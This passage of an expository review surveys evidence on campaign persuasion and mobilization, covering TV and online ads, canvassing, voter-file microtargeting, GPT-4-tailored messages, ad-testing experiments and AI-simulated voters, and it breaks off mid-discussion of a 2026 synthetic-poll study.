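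Fayette and Shelby counties in Illinois are a typical pair. They are adjacent and quite rural, with about 22,000 residents each. Counties along a market border usually hold only a small part of the market's population, so campaigns have little reason to tailor their advertising to them. Differences in advertising across the border should therefore be close to random.

Comparing such pairs, Spenkuch and Toniatti found that when the average person saw about 22 more advertisements for one candidate than for the other, the margin moved by roughly half a percentage point. The effect was nearly twice as large in counties with fewer college graduates. Total turnout hardly changed.

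The same kind of comparison shows larger effects for less prominent offices. The next table uses county results from American elections between 2000 and 2018. It shows how much a candidate's share of the two-party vote rises when local television stations air 100 more advertisements for that candidate than for the opponent in the last two months of the campaign.

| Office | Gain in vote share (percentage points) |
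|---|---|
| President | 0.02–0.03 |
| U.S. senator | 0.04–0.06 |
| Governor | 0.06–0.09 |
| U.S. representative | 0.08–0.09 |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 |

In surveys, almost everyone could rate the presidential candidates, but 20% to 40% could not rate candidates for Congress. An advertisement for state treasurer may be the first thing a voter hears about the candidate. An extra vote gained through television advertising costs about $365 in a presidential race, $200 in a Senate race and $125 in a race for governor. These prices depend on the thousandth advertisement working as well as the first, which seems roughly true except at very high levels of advertising.

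Researchers disagree about how television advertising gains these votes. Spenkuch and Toniatti attribute much of the effect to turnout. They compared registered Democrats and Republicans who lived near the border between two markets and found that turnout shifted in favor of the party that advertised more. Higher turnout for one party could roughly offset lower turnout for the other, which would explain why total turnout stayed the same.

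Advertising for one office does little for the party's candidates for other offices, which points toward persuasion instead. When a presidential advertisement brings people to the polls, they usually vote for the party's other candidates too, so those candidates should gain about as much. County turnout records from 2008 to 2018 also show no consistent link between a party's advertising and its supporters' turnout. On balance, advertising in less prominent races seems to work mainly by persuasion, but the question is still open for presidential races.

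### How near-zero effects and real gains can both be true

An average effect of zero in experiments is consistent with a half-point gain in margin from television, because that gain is only a quarter of a point of vote share, well inside Kalla and Broockman's interval of −0.29 to 0.55 for contact close to an election. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a small effect, a simple experiment with no background information about its participants would need about 630,000 people in each group. Asking people beforehand how they plan to vote greatly reduces that number, but most field experiments are still far too small.

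The social media experiment has the same limitation, despite its size. Its results for Facebook are compatible with anything from a small net loss of votes to a gain of 30 per $1,000 of presidential advertising, with a best estimate of about 14. Allcott and colleagues point out that Spenkuch and Toniatti's figures for television imply about six votes per $1,000. So although the experiment detected no effect for Facebook, advertising there could have won several times as many votes per dollar as television.

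Opposing campaigns' advertising also cancels out. In a close presidential race, both sides usually advertise heavily in the same places. If each gains half a point from its own advertising, the result doesn't change, but a candidate who stopped advertising would lose half a point. This helps explain why campaigns spend so much on advertising even though it seldom decides an election.

But cancelling out cannot explain the results of experiments on individuals. The opponent doesn't know who is in the treatment group, so it cannot send those people extra messages in reply. When such an experiment finds no effect, it is probably because one more contact did very little, given everything else voters had heard. Kalla and Broockman make this point against an old argument that campaign effects are large but hidden by competition.

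Timing accounts for some of the remaining difference. The county comparisons cover advertising that continued up to election day, so its effects had little time to fade, whereas the effects of a single visit in June have five months to fade.

A whole campaign may also have a larger effect than the sum of its separate contacts. Most field experiments measure the effect of one extra contact, while a real campaign may reach the same person dozens of times. Kalla and Broockman accept that many effects, each too small to detect, could together decide some elections. They suggest that a party could test this by randomly assigning whole campaign strategies to different legislative districts.

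Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, doubt that the total effect would be large. They argue that research tends to overstate what campaigns achieve because it isolates one element from the noise of a real election or takes place before voters' party loyalties are fully active. Their argument seems right for American presidential elections but is much weaker for races in which voters barely know the candidates.

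### Evidence from other countries

Results from outside the United States are fewer but often more encouraging for campaigns. *How Do Voters Respond to Information* (2013) describes an experiment in an Italian city whose mayor was running for reelection. The mayor's campaign randomly assigned different messages to different areas, and the messages changed the official vote shares in those areas. Spenkuch and Toniatti report a gain of about 4.1 points from messages about the mayor's competence and personal qualities. Messages about the mayor's ideology had less effect, and phone calls worked better than mail.

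In *The Effects of Political Advertising* (2023), Esteban Casanelles compared the number of advertisements near voters' homes with local results in Spain, where official campaigns last two weeks. A party won a larger share of the vote where it advertised more densely. Parties choose where to advertise, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment would provide.

The effects of online advertising are less certain. Allcott and colleagues converted the results of several earlier experiments to a common scale. In Berlin's 2016 state election, Facebook and Google ads for the Christian Democrats gained about 0.9 votes per 1,000 views. In Mexico's 2018 municipal elections, Facebook ads about how incumbents had performed gained about 23 votes per 1,000 views. The Mexican figure is far higher than any of the American ones, but neither it nor the Berlin figure is statistically distinguishable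 from zero.

Spenkuch and Toniatti note that several well-designed studies have found large effects of political advertising in newer democracies. This fits the American pattern, since voters with weaker party loyalties and less information have more reason to respond to ads. The near-zero average effect in American general elections is therefore a poor guide to what a campaign could achieve in a country with new parties or little political news.

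### Turnout and the public record

Persuasion is hard to measure partly because the ballot is secret, but American public records show who voted. A 2002 law requires every state to keep a single computerized list of its registered voters, with their addresses and the elections they voted in. A campaign can encourage a randomly chosen half of its supporters to vote and later look up who in each half voted.

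Researchers can't do the same for persuasion, so they either ask people how they voted or randomly choose whole precincts, the small areas for which officials publish vote totals. Kalla and Broockman found an average effect of −0.02 points in the precinct experiments, so inaccurate survey answers probably don't explain their results. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) also used precincts to test online advertisements, which were shown more than 1.1 million times, and found little effect on the Democratic vote share.

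With better measurement, researchers have learned more about mobilization than about persuasion. Enos and Fowler, in *Aggregate Effects of Large-Scale Campaigns on Voter Turnout*, give averages from more than 200 experiments. An attempt to visit someone raised turnout by 1.0 percentage point, a piece of mail by 0.7 points and a phone call by 0.4 points. These averages include everyone the experiments targeted, even people who were out or didn't pick up the phone, so the effect on those whom a canvasser or caller reached was larger.

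Kalla and Broockman concluded that mobilization was probably the better use of canvassers in 2016. If talking to a canvasser raises turnout among 100 supporters by two points, roughly as it did in North Carolina, the candidate's lead grows by two votes. Persuasive conversations with 100 voters, at the average effect of 0.58 points, would add a little over one vote to the lead, and the true effect may be zero. But mobilization is limited by the number of supporters who might otherwise stay at home.

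Campaigns can also use the record of who voted in their messages. In a 1998 experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, mail had almost no effect on turnout. Researchers later tried social pressure, for example by reminding people that others can find out whether they voted. The best-known test is in a 2008 paper by Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer. Kalla told Grossmann that mail became a very effective and inexpensive way to raise turnout once researchers added such ideas from psychology. He takes this as a reason not to give up on persuasion, since someone who judged mail by the New Haven result would have missed the later improvements.

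### What whole campaigns do to turnout

Enos and Fowler studied the combined effect of all mobilization in the 2012 presidential election. They nearly reversed Spenkuch and Toniatti's method by comparing people in the same media market but in different states. Boston television, for instance, reaches both New Hampshire, which was a battleground, and Massachusetts, which was not. Viewers in both states saw the same advertisements and news, but only those in New Hampshire got many visits, calls and letters.

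Turnout was seven to eight percentage points higher in the most heavily targeted states than in places the campaigns ignored. Enos and Fowler estimate that campaigning brought an additional 2.6 million people to the polls.

A rough calculation shows how small effects could add up to this. In Nevada, Mitt Romney's campaign attempted about 5 phone calls, 0.7 pieces of mail and 0.5 visits for every eligible voter. If each attempt had the average effect found in experiments, together they would raise turnout by

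5 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1.0 ≈ 3 percentage points.

A similar effort by Barack Obama's campaign would bring the total to about 6 points, close to Enos and Fowler's estimate. The calculation assumes that the fifth call works as well as the first. Their data are consistent with this, since turnout rose roughly in line with the number of contacts, without leveling off.

People in battleground states might also vote more because they know their vote could decide the election. Enos and Fowler tested this explanation. Before the 2012 campaign began, people on the two sides of a state border were equally interested in politics and equally likely to say they would vote. They had also voted at similar rates in 2010. And in presidential elections before 2008, when campaigns contacted far fewer people, turnout in the closest states was only slightly higher than elsewhere. Campaigning is therefore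 the most likely cause of the higher turnout, although these checks cannot exclude every other difference between states.

Campaigning brought out millions of extra voters, but the two parties gained about equally, so most of the effect on the margin cancelled out. Turnout rose by 11.3 points in the group predicted to be most Republican and by 10.8 points in the group predicted to be most Democratic. These figures don't show the large advantage in data and technology that news reports had credited to Obama's campaign.

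Online advertising has not yet been shown to have a similar effect. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) evaluated an $8.9 million social media program that ran for eight months before the 2020 presidential election. The program aimed to persuade voters with low or moderate levels of political information in five battleground states to choose Biden over Trump. The experiment, with two million people, was large enough to detect even a small change in turnout, but it found no evidence of one on average.

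The program did seem to affect people's turnout differently depending on how likely they were to support Trump, as estimated by a statistical model. An advertisement can therefore change who votes without changing how many people vote. But the researchers could not determine from official records whether the program changed people's choice of candidate, which was its main aim.

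## Choosing which voters to contact and what to tell them

Calls, visits and advertisements have small effects on average, but some people may respond to them while others don't. A campaign that could identify the people who respond would win more votes from the same number of contacts. Campaigns attempt this through microtargeting, which uses several personal characteristics together to choose who gets a message, what the message is, or both. American campaigns' records are good for predicting who will vote and for whom, but much worse for predicting whose vote a message would change.

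### From the voter file to a contact list

Nickerson and Rogers (2014), in *Political Campaigns and Big Data*, describe how a campaign turns public records into a list of people to contact:

1. The campaign starts with the voter file, the official list of registered voters and the elections they voted in. It also gives each person's date of birth and, in some states, party or race.
2. It adds census figures for the neighborhood, past results from the precinct, and data from commercial firms. It also adds its own records of who has donated, volunteered, opened its emails or talked to a canvasser.
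3. It asks a sample of voters whom they support and fits a statistical model that links their answers to the data. The model then gives everyone in the file a support score from 0 to 100. A similar model, fitted to past voting, produces a turnout score.
4. It chooses people by their scores. To mobilize, it contacts likely supporters who may not vote. To persuade, it often contacts likely voters with middling support scores.

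Commercial data are less useful than their reputation suggests. The most useful purchase is a current phone number, because a volunteer can talk to 10 to 15 people an hour by phone but only two to four at the door. Data on magazine subscriptions and car purchases are expensive and cover few people. Most such data do not improve a prediction once the model includes a person's past behavior.

In *Hacking the Electorate*, Hersh (2015) likewise argues that campaigns learn most of what they know about voters from a few kinds of public records. Campaigns therefore behave differently from state to state, putting more effort into mobilizing partisans and racial minorities where public records show party or race. In a review of the book, Pack says that British parties also rely on a little data of their own and much more public information.

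Scores have changed whom campaigns contact. In 2004, Democratic-leaning groups in Ohio mostly contacted likely Democrats, including many who were certain to vote anyway. By 2008, they concentrated on likely Democrats with low turnout scores and on likely voters with middling support scores.

The benefit of support scores for mobilization is easy to calculate. Suppose a precinct has 1,000 registered voters, split evenly between two sides, and contact raises a person's chance of voting by one percentage point. In the older method that Nickerson and Rogers describe, a campaign asks people whom they support, gets answers from half, and then contacts everyone except the opponents it has identified. It reaches 500 supporters and 250 opponents, for a net gain of 2.5 votes. If the campaign instead contacts only the people a support score classifies as supporters, and the score is wrong about 15%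 of people on each side, it reaches 425 supporters and 75 opponents, for a net gain of 3.5 votes.

Nickerson and Rogers make similar assumptions for every precinct in Florida and estimate that using scores would have gained Barack Obama 8,525 more votes there in 2012 than the older method. That is 11% of his margin in the state, and a gain of that size would have been enough to decide the 2000 presidential election.

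### Why a support score does not identify persuadable voters

A support score of 50 means that about half of the people with similar data support the candidate. It doesn't mean that any of them are undecided. To choose whom to persuade, a campaign needs a different quantity, which statisticians call the individual treatment effect:

effect of contact = chance of voting for the candidate if contacted − chance of voting for the candidate if not contacted

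The table shows how this can differ from the support score for four imaginary voters.

| Voter | Support score | Chance without contact | Chance with contact | Effect of contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm supporter | 50 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Firm opponent | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Undecided voter | 50 | 50% | 52% | 2 points |
| Opponent's supporter who disagrees with the opponent on one important issue | 20 | 20% | 25% | 5 points |

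A campaign that contacts everyone with a middling score wastes two of its three contacts and misses the most responsive person.

A campaign cannot observe the effect of a call on an individual voter, because the same person cannot both receive and not receive the call. It can only run a randomized experiment, compare the average effects on different kinds of people, and assume that others like them will respond similarly. Nickerson and Rogers call the resulting prediction a responsiveness score.

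Comparing effects between groups requires very large experiments. If researchers split their participants into two equal groups, the standard error of the difference between the groups' effects is about twice that of the overall effect. They therefore need about four times as many people to detect a difference between the groups as reliably as an overall effect of the same size. Dividing participants by several characteristics at once makes differences even harder to detect.

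The data also lack the information most relevant to persuadability. Researchers who study it look at how much people know about politics, what they value, and whether they agree with different parties on different issues. Hersh writes in his chapter *Persuadable Voters in the Eyes of the Persuaders* that essentially no public, commercial or party records show which voters are persuadable. He told MIT Technology Review (*Voters, Algorithms, and Persuasion*, 2015) that party, age, gender and neighborhood don't really predict it either.

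Most of the voter scores of that time came from simple methods taught to undergraduates, so better AI could improve on them. But a model can't infer an attitude that is unrelated to anything in the data. In Oregon's 2008 Senate race, the abortion-rights group had to survey voters to find the ones who shared its view.

### What a better list is worth

Suppose a campaign can contact 50,000 people from a much longer list. Contact makes half of the people on the list one percentage point more likely to vote for the candidate. It either has no effect on the other half or, in a less favorable case, makes them half a point less likely to do so.

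| How the campaign chooses | Responsive people contacted | Votes gained if the others don't move | Votes gained if the others move away |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 25,000 | 250 | 125 |
| With a score that makes 60% of contacts responsive | 30,000 | 300 | 200 |
| With perfect knowledge | 50,000 | 500 | 500 |

If the message has no effect on the others, using the imperfect score adds 50 votes, as much as a message that worked 20% better on everyone who responds. The score helps more when some people react badly to the message, because it also avoids losses. Nickerson and Rogers say that persuasion experiments quite often find this backlash.

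Their own example uses Florida's 8.5 million voters and assumes that contact has an average effect of two points, which is at the high end of what experiments have found. It also assumes that the score can identify the most responsive fifth of voters, who respond three times as strongly as average. A campaign that can contact only a fifth of the electorate then gains 102,000 votes with the score, instead of 34,000 without it. One that can contact four fifths gains 204,000 instead of 136,000, and one that contacts everyone gains nothing from the score. Small campaigns therefore have the most to gain from targeting, but they are the least able to pay for data and analysts.

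If the campaign reached only half of the people it tried to contact, using the score would add 17,000 votes, or 0.2% of the total. In a two-candidate race, this could change the margin by 34,000 votes, almost half of Obama's margin in Florida. These figures are illustrations, because Nickerson and Rogers assumed the effect sizes rather than measuring them.

Allied groups can also waste a good score by using it to contact the same people. American law prevents some of these groups from coordinating to avoid the overlap. Nickerson and Rogers expect a fifth or sixth contact to achieve less than the first, although Enos and Fowler found no such decline in their study of turnout in 2012.

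### The persuasion score in Obama's 2012 campaign

Obama's reelection campaign built its persuasion score from an unusually large experiment. Nickerson, who directed the campaign's experiments, describes it in *Persuasion and Persistence* (2025). The campaign paired 750,000 registered voters in 19 competitive states with people who closely resembled them, and randomly assigned one member of each pair to get a call from a volunteer. In January and February 2012, volunteers tried 345,481 numbers and completed 54,649 calls. They gave their persuasive message only to people who weren't certain of their choice.

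A few days later, a separate company that didn't know about the experiment surveyed members of both groups. Among people who named a candidate, Obama had 48.1% in the group assigned to get calls and 46.0% in the other. Only 38% of the people surveyed in the first group had talked to a volunteer, so the effect on those people was larger, at about 5.3 points (95% confidence interval roughly 1 to 9 points).

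In a follow-up survey six weeks after the calls ended, the estimated effect was still 5.0 points, but after about twelve weeks it was −1.2 points. Nickerson concludes that the effect lasted for weeks and then disappeared. This pattern fits other early experiments, but both follow-up estimates have standard errors of more than 4 points, so the data don't show clearly when the effect faded.

The campaign's analysts then looked for characteristics that predicted a strong response to the calls. The campaign used the resulting score to choose whom to reach with television, online advertising and volunteers. This was better than relying on support scores because it started from measured responses, but there are good reasons to doubt how accurate the score was.

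The overall effect had a standard error of 2.1 points. If the analysts had compared two halves of the sample, the difference would have had a standard error of about 4.2 points, so only a gap of more than 8 points would have been statistically significant. The campaign checked the score in several ways. For example, it confirmed that people with high scores more often told pollsters they were undecided. But undecided voters aren't necessarily the ones who respond to a call. A score based on phone calls in February may also be a poor predictor of who will respond to television advertising in October.

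Nickerson reports no test of how many votes using the score gained. When The Intercept (2015) asked him whether anyone could quantify the value big data added, he said no. He also said the gains in persuasion were much larger for small campaigns.

### Working America's targeted canvassing

Working America went further in 2016 by measuring the results of changing its targeting. Early in the campaign, it ran canvassing experiments to find groups of voters who responded, then sent its canvassers mainly to those groups. Kalla and Broockman report in *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters about Candidates* that, compared with targeting based on polls, experience and intuition, this added 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race and 9.3 in another state's Senate race.

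The evidence in their article is weaker than it appears from these numbers. For the targeted canvassing, Kalla and Broockman compared changes in opinion between people whom canvassers reached and people whom they didn't. People weren't randomly assigned to these groups, so the comparison is valid only if both groups would have changed in the same way without the canvassing. People who answer the door in October might have been moving toward the candidate anyway.

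| Race | Estimated gain in support (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| President, Ohio | 2.75 | 0.30 to 5.20 |
| Senate, Ohio | −0.83 | −4.84 to 3.19 |
| President, North Carolina | −1.00 | −3.94 to 1.94 |
| Senate, North Carolina | 2.50 | −3.38 to 8.38 |

Only the result for the presidential race in Ohio is statistically significant. Its gain of 2.75 points in support corresponds to about 5.5 votes of margin per 100 conversations, so it is probably the basis for the figure of 5.6. Neither Senate estimate comes close to 9.3 votes, even when doubled in the same way. If targeting had no effect and the four tests were independent, there would still be about a 19% chance of at least one significant result. The four estimates average about 0.9 points, which is not distinguishable from zero.

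Kalla and Broockman think the targeting probably worked but warn that the result could be a fluke. They add that the method finds persuadable groups only in some elections and takes a lot of money and skill. A more convincing test would randomly assign some areas to the targeted list and others to an ordinary list, then compare the official results.

### What Cambridge Analytica claimed

The best-known microtargeting firm, Cambridge Analytica, published much less evidence than Obama's campaign or Working America. The British company used personal data from millions of Facebook users to make political advertisements, including some for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign (Druckman 2023, *Persuasive Political Targeting*). This does not show that the advertisements changed votes.

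One of the firm's boldest claims is that a 2010 campaign in Trinidad and Tobago discouraged enough young black people from voting to swing an election. In *Political Influence Through Microtargeting*, Eldar and Hidir (2025) describe the campaign, called "Do So!", as criticizing the political system itself. They think it most likely did affect the outcome, but their source is a 2019 documentary in which the firm's claim appears. They cite no comparison of turnout between young people the campaign reached and similar people it didn't.

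Their own mathematical model does explain why a campaign might target its opponent's supporters to reduce turnout. Suppose a supporter has a 73% chance of voting, and political content makes people reconsider what they want. Four times in five, the content strengthens this supporter's preference and raises the chance of voting to about 80%, but one time in five it creates doubt and lowers the chance to about 40%. The average falls to 72%, so a campaign in this position should send the content to the other side's supporters instead of its own. The effect is only one percentage point, and it reverses under other assumptions about how strongly people must prefer a candidate before they bother to vote.

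Field studies of whether microtargeting affects turnout have had mixed results. Eldar and Hidir cite a 2020 study by Liberini and colleagues that found an effect and a 2022 study by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and Stalinski that found no significant effect.

### Matching the message to the voter

Instead of choosing whom to contact, a campaign can send different messages to different people. In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), Ben Tappin and four colleagues measured how much this adds. MIT News' *Study* describes the two phases of their main survey experiment:

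1. More than 23,000 people watched one of many video advertisements, or none, about either an immigration bill or a universal basic income. Their answers showed which advertisements worked best for which kinds of people.
2. More than 5,000 other people took part in a test of different strategies. Some saw the advertisement that had worked best overall, some saw one chosen at random, and some saw the one that a model predicted would work best for a person like them. The model used between one and four personal characteristics.

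The matched advertisements were about 70% more persuasive than the best single advertisement. Matching on one characteristic, such as party, worked as well as matching on several. Druckman adds that the matched advertisements were about three times as persuasive as randomly chosen ones, so the best single advertisement was about 75% more persuasive than a random one. A campaign could therefore get much of the benefit without personal data by showing everyone that advertisement.

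Matching helped much more for one of the two policies than for the other. In a second experiment, which used advertisements about many issues, the matched advertisements did no better than the single best advertisement.

Extra characteristics didn't help, perhaps partly because they left too little data on each group. Four yes-or-no characteristics divide people into 16 groups, so each advertisement is tested on far fewer people per group. A much larger first phase might therefore find a benefit that this experiment missed.

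Druckman's review also reports mixed results for simpler kinds of matching. In the 2006 race for governor of California, messages that emphasized Latino support for a candidate won over some Latino Republicans and independents. Framing environmental protection in terms of purity made conservatives more supportive of it, but in another study, conservatives did not respond to religious or economic arguments about climate change.

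Some of the disagreement probably comes from what researchers compare. In one experiment on climate change, a message matched to Republicans' motivation at the time worked better than one that wasn't. But a campaign needs to know whether a matched message works better than the best single message it could send to everyone, which is a harder test.

Matched messages can also reach the wrong people. Flores and Coppock (2018) found that showing an advertisement in Spanish rather than English raised a candidate's support among bilingual voters but lowered it among people who spoke only English. If a message loses twice as much support from each unintended viewer as it gains from each intended one, more than two thirds of its audience must be intended viewers for it to help. Campaigns can reduce this risk by choosing messages that work well for a group without mentioning the group.

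### Messages tailored by language models

Language models can write a message tailored to each voter at almost no cost. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested whether such tailoring makes messages more persuasive, using 8,587 people and four political issues. For some participants, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote messages using personal and political details they had provided. These messages shifted opinion by 4.83 points on average, compared with 6.20 points for messages written without the details.

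The difference could easily be due to chance. Based on the reported figures, any true advantage for the tailored messages was unlikely to exceed about one point. Changing the number and type of personal details had no clear effect.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), which reports two American experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on schools with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's initial view with a general message, a tailored message or one of two kinds of short conversation. Most versions moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points and also made people more willing to vote for a candidate who held the view GPT-4 argued for. The tailored message did no better than the general one. The experiments could reliably detect differences of more than about 1.5 points, so a 70% advantage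 like the one Tappin's team found would probably have shown up.

Differences in design may explain why Tappin's team found a benefit and these experiments did not. Tappin's model chose among advertisements using the measured responses of thousands of earlier viewers, whereas GPT-4 had to predict what would persuade each person from a description alone. When Argyle and colleagues compared summaries of the arguments, the tailored and general messages made largely the same points, so GPT-4's predictions apparently varied little from person to person.

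The general messages in Argyle's experiments were also partly targeted, because GPT-4 argued in a liberal direction to people with conservative views on the issue and in a conservative direction to people with liberal views. If one characteristic provides most of the benefit of matching, as in Tappin's experiment, further personal details may have added little beyond a person's side on the issue.

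These results don't rule out effective tailoring by AI. Argyle and colleagues cite other experiments in which tailoring helped language models, and they suggest that harder-to-obtain information or repeated contact might matter more than the details they used. A newer model might also make better use of the same details than GPT-4 did.

A newer model would still need evidence about which messages work on which voters. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that a company advertising a product on Facebook can learn whether each person bought it and keep improving its targeting. A political campaign seldom gets such reliable information about voters' opinions and choices.

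## Learning during a campaign from experiments and simulated voters

A campaign learns the election result only on election day, when it is too late to use it. Until then, it has to optimize proxy outcomes, mainly how people answer a survey right after seeing a message.

### How a campaign tests an advertisement

Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analyzed 146 experiments that American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through Swayable, a company that tests advertisements. All the campaigns were Democratic or left-leaning. A typical test has five steps:

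1. The campaign produces several video ads, at about $15,000 each.
2. Swayable recruits people online, in the whole country or in the states that matter to the campaign. This costs about $2.50 a person.
3. A computer randomly assigns each person to watch one of the ads or a placebo, such as a public service announcement about texting while driving.
4. Everyone rates how likely they are to vote for the candidate, how favorably they see the candidate, or both, on a scale from 0 to 10. An ad's estimated effect is the difference between the average answer of its viewers and that of the placebo group.
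5. The campaign picks the ad with the best result and buys airtime for it.

Swayable tested ads in 6 of the 30 closest House races in 2018 and in 20 of the 36 closest in 2022. Swayable says in its marketing piece *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* that it worked for the overwhelming majority of battleground House campaigns in 2025.

### How much advertisements differ

The archive covers 617 ads and more than 500,000 participants. The last column of the table shows how much the ads' true effects varied, after removing the variation that chance alone would produce.

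| Election | People per ad | Average effect on vote choice (points) | Standard deviation of true effects (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, offices below president | 479 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, offices below president | 348 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, president | 717 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The standard deviation of the ads' effects is about half the average effect, so ads commonly work 50% better or worse than average. The evidence for this variation is weakest for the lower offices in 2020, where the data are barely compatible with no variation.

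It is much harder to predict which ads will work well. Research assistants coded each ad for features that academics or consultants consider important, including its tone, its messenger and whether it appeals to anger. Almost none of these features consistently predicted success. In both sets of 2020 races, pushier ads did more to make people like the candidate, but they did not consistently do more to win votes. The assistants also often disagreed about which ads were pushy.

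According to *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, the main ad features together explained 32% of the variation in effects on vote choice in 2018 and 39% in the down-ballot races of 2020, but none in the presidential race. The features that helped in 2018 generally did not help in 2020. One likely reason is that voters hear each ad alongside everything else in the campaign. For example, an ad about a candidate's experience may work better after the opponent has attacked that experience.

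Hewitt and colleagues simulated a Senate campaign to estimate what testing is worth. They assumed that untested television advertising wins one vote per $200. In the simulation, the best plan was to spend 10% to 13% of the media budget on making and testing ads. With a budget of $1 million, testing added 1,581 votes to the 5,000 that the campaign would otherwise gain. With $5 million, it added 15,197 votes to the 25,000 otherwise gained. The benefit of testing grew almost tenfold when the budget grew fivefold, because a richer campaign can test more ads and then show the best one to more people.

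These simulated gains depend on the assumption that every ad loses the same proportion of its effect between the survey and the field, where effects are roughly a hundredth as large. Nobody has tested this assumption properly, and it would be wrong if some effects last longer than others. Suppose one ad gains 2 points immediately and keeps 10% of its effect until election day, while another gains 1.5 points and keeps 20%. A campaign relying on the test would pick the first ad, although the second wins more votes (0.3 points against 0.2).

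Some indirect evidence supports the assumption. When researchers retested policy ads after six months, those that had done better the first time tended to do better again. Four of the eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable, but the archive includes every test that met the study's criteria, whatever the result.

### What professionals can predict

Campaigns need tests partly because their staff often can't tell which messages will persuade people. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) collected 172 written messages on 21 issues, such as legalizing marijuana and canceling student debt. They measured each message's effect in a survey experiment, then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict the results.

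Political practitioners and members of the public both did barely better than chance at predicting which messages persuade. The public overestimated the messages' effects, but after correcting for this, the practitioners were not meaningfully better. Very experienced practitioners and those who considered themselves experts on an issue did no better either. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), 91% of the practitioners worked directly on messaging, so the result wasn't due to sampling staff in unrelated roles.

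Stafford reports in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, citing an interview with Broockman, that the practitioners' guesses didn't agree with one another. The profession therefore seems to have no shared view of what works, not even a mistaken one. The messages were short texts about policies, so professionals might judge video ads about candidates better, but Hewitt and colleagues' results give little reason to expect it.

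### How many people a test needs

When planning an experiment, researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists, and a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. The number of people needed in each of two groups is then about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where δ is the effect and σ is the standard deviation of people's answers. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If half of voters support a candidate, σ is 50 percentage points. Detecting a difference of one point therefore takes 2 × 7.84 × 2,500, or about 39,000 people per group. Half a point takes four times as many, because the formula squares δ.

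Asking people about the candidate before they see the ad reduces the number of people the experiment needs, because most differences between their answers reflect views they already held, and the analysis can subtract those. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of *r*, the experiment needs 1 − *r*² times as many people.

| Correlation with earlier answer | People per group to detect 1 point | People per group to detect 0.5 points |
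|---|---|---|
| No earlier answer | 39,200 | 156,800 |
| 0.8 | 14,100 | 56,400 |
| 0.9 | 7,400 | 29,800 |
| 0.95 | 3,800 | 15,300 |

Two ads picked at random from the 2020 presidential race typically differed in effect by about half a point. Even with a correlation of 0.9, a campaign would need almost 30,000 people per ad to detect that difference reliably, but Swayable's tests used 717.

A campaign doesn't need that much certainty, however. It has to run one of its ads, so it benefits on average from choosing the one that looks best, even if the test is often wrong. The expected gain over an average ad is

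gain = τ × ρ × *c*

where τ is the standard deviation of the ads' true effects and ρ is the correlation between measured and true effects. The last term, *c*, is how far the best of a set typically stands above its average, in standard deviations. For five ads, *c* is 1.16. The next table applies the formula to five ads for the lower offices of 2020, assuming that earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.9.

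| People per ad | ρ | Improvement over an average ad | Cost of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 348 | 0.37 | 17% | $4,350 |
| 2,000 | 0.69 | 32% | $25,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 42% | $125,000 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 46% | – |

A test that costs a few thousand dollars can provide more than a third of the possible benefit, even though it is far too small for an academic journal.

### Adaptive tests and fundraising emails

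An adaptive experiment uses early results to decide which ads later participants see, so it can measure the leading ads more precisely with the same number of participants. Suppose a campaign has eight ads and 8,000 participants. An ordinary test would show each ad to 1,000 people. An adaptive test could have three rounds of equal size and drop the worse half of the remaining ads after each of the first two. About 2,300 people would then see each of the last two ads, and the standard errors of those ads' results would be about a third smaller than in the ordinary test.

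With only about 330 viewers per ad in the first round, bad luck can eliminate the best ad. The results also overstate how well the winning ad works, since good luck probably helped it survive. Adapting brings little benefit when there are only two ads, because comparing them requires many viewers for both.

Changing a test midway also complicates the analysis. Swayable added or removed an ad partway through eleven of its experiments and let an algorithm adjust how many people saw each of the others. Hewitt and colleagues could not easily reconstruct the resulting probabilities of seeing each ad, so they discarded all the data collected after each change.

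Fundraising emails are much easier to test. A campaign can send several versions to random parts of its mailing list and see within hours how much each one raises. Detecting an increase from 0.2% to 0.3% in the share of recipients who donate takes about 39,000 people per version, the same number as for a one-point change in vote share, but these people are already on the list and an extra email costs almost nothing. With a million addresses, a campaign could test ten versions in the morning, send the best one to the remaining 600,000 people in the afternoon and start again the next day.

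Software that writes and tests messages can learn much faster about donations than about votes. But money is only a means to winning, and same-day donations can mislead even as a measure of fundraising. An alarming email may raise the most by evening but cause many people to unsubscribe.

### Simulated voters

A campaign could test far more messages if it didn't need real people to respond to them. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) describes focus groups made up of hundreds or thousands of AI-generated voters. Usually, a language model gets a description of a person, such as a 45-year-old independent from Ohio, and answers questions as that person might. Researchers call a set of these answers a silicon sample. A digital twin is a simulation based on detailed information about one real person.

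The 2026 midterm elections provided a good test because the results could not have been in the model's training data. For Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, Morris, Leff and Enns created 1,000 simulated voters in each of 14 states with competitive races. They used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to estimate how each would vote and finalized their forecasts five weeks before the election.

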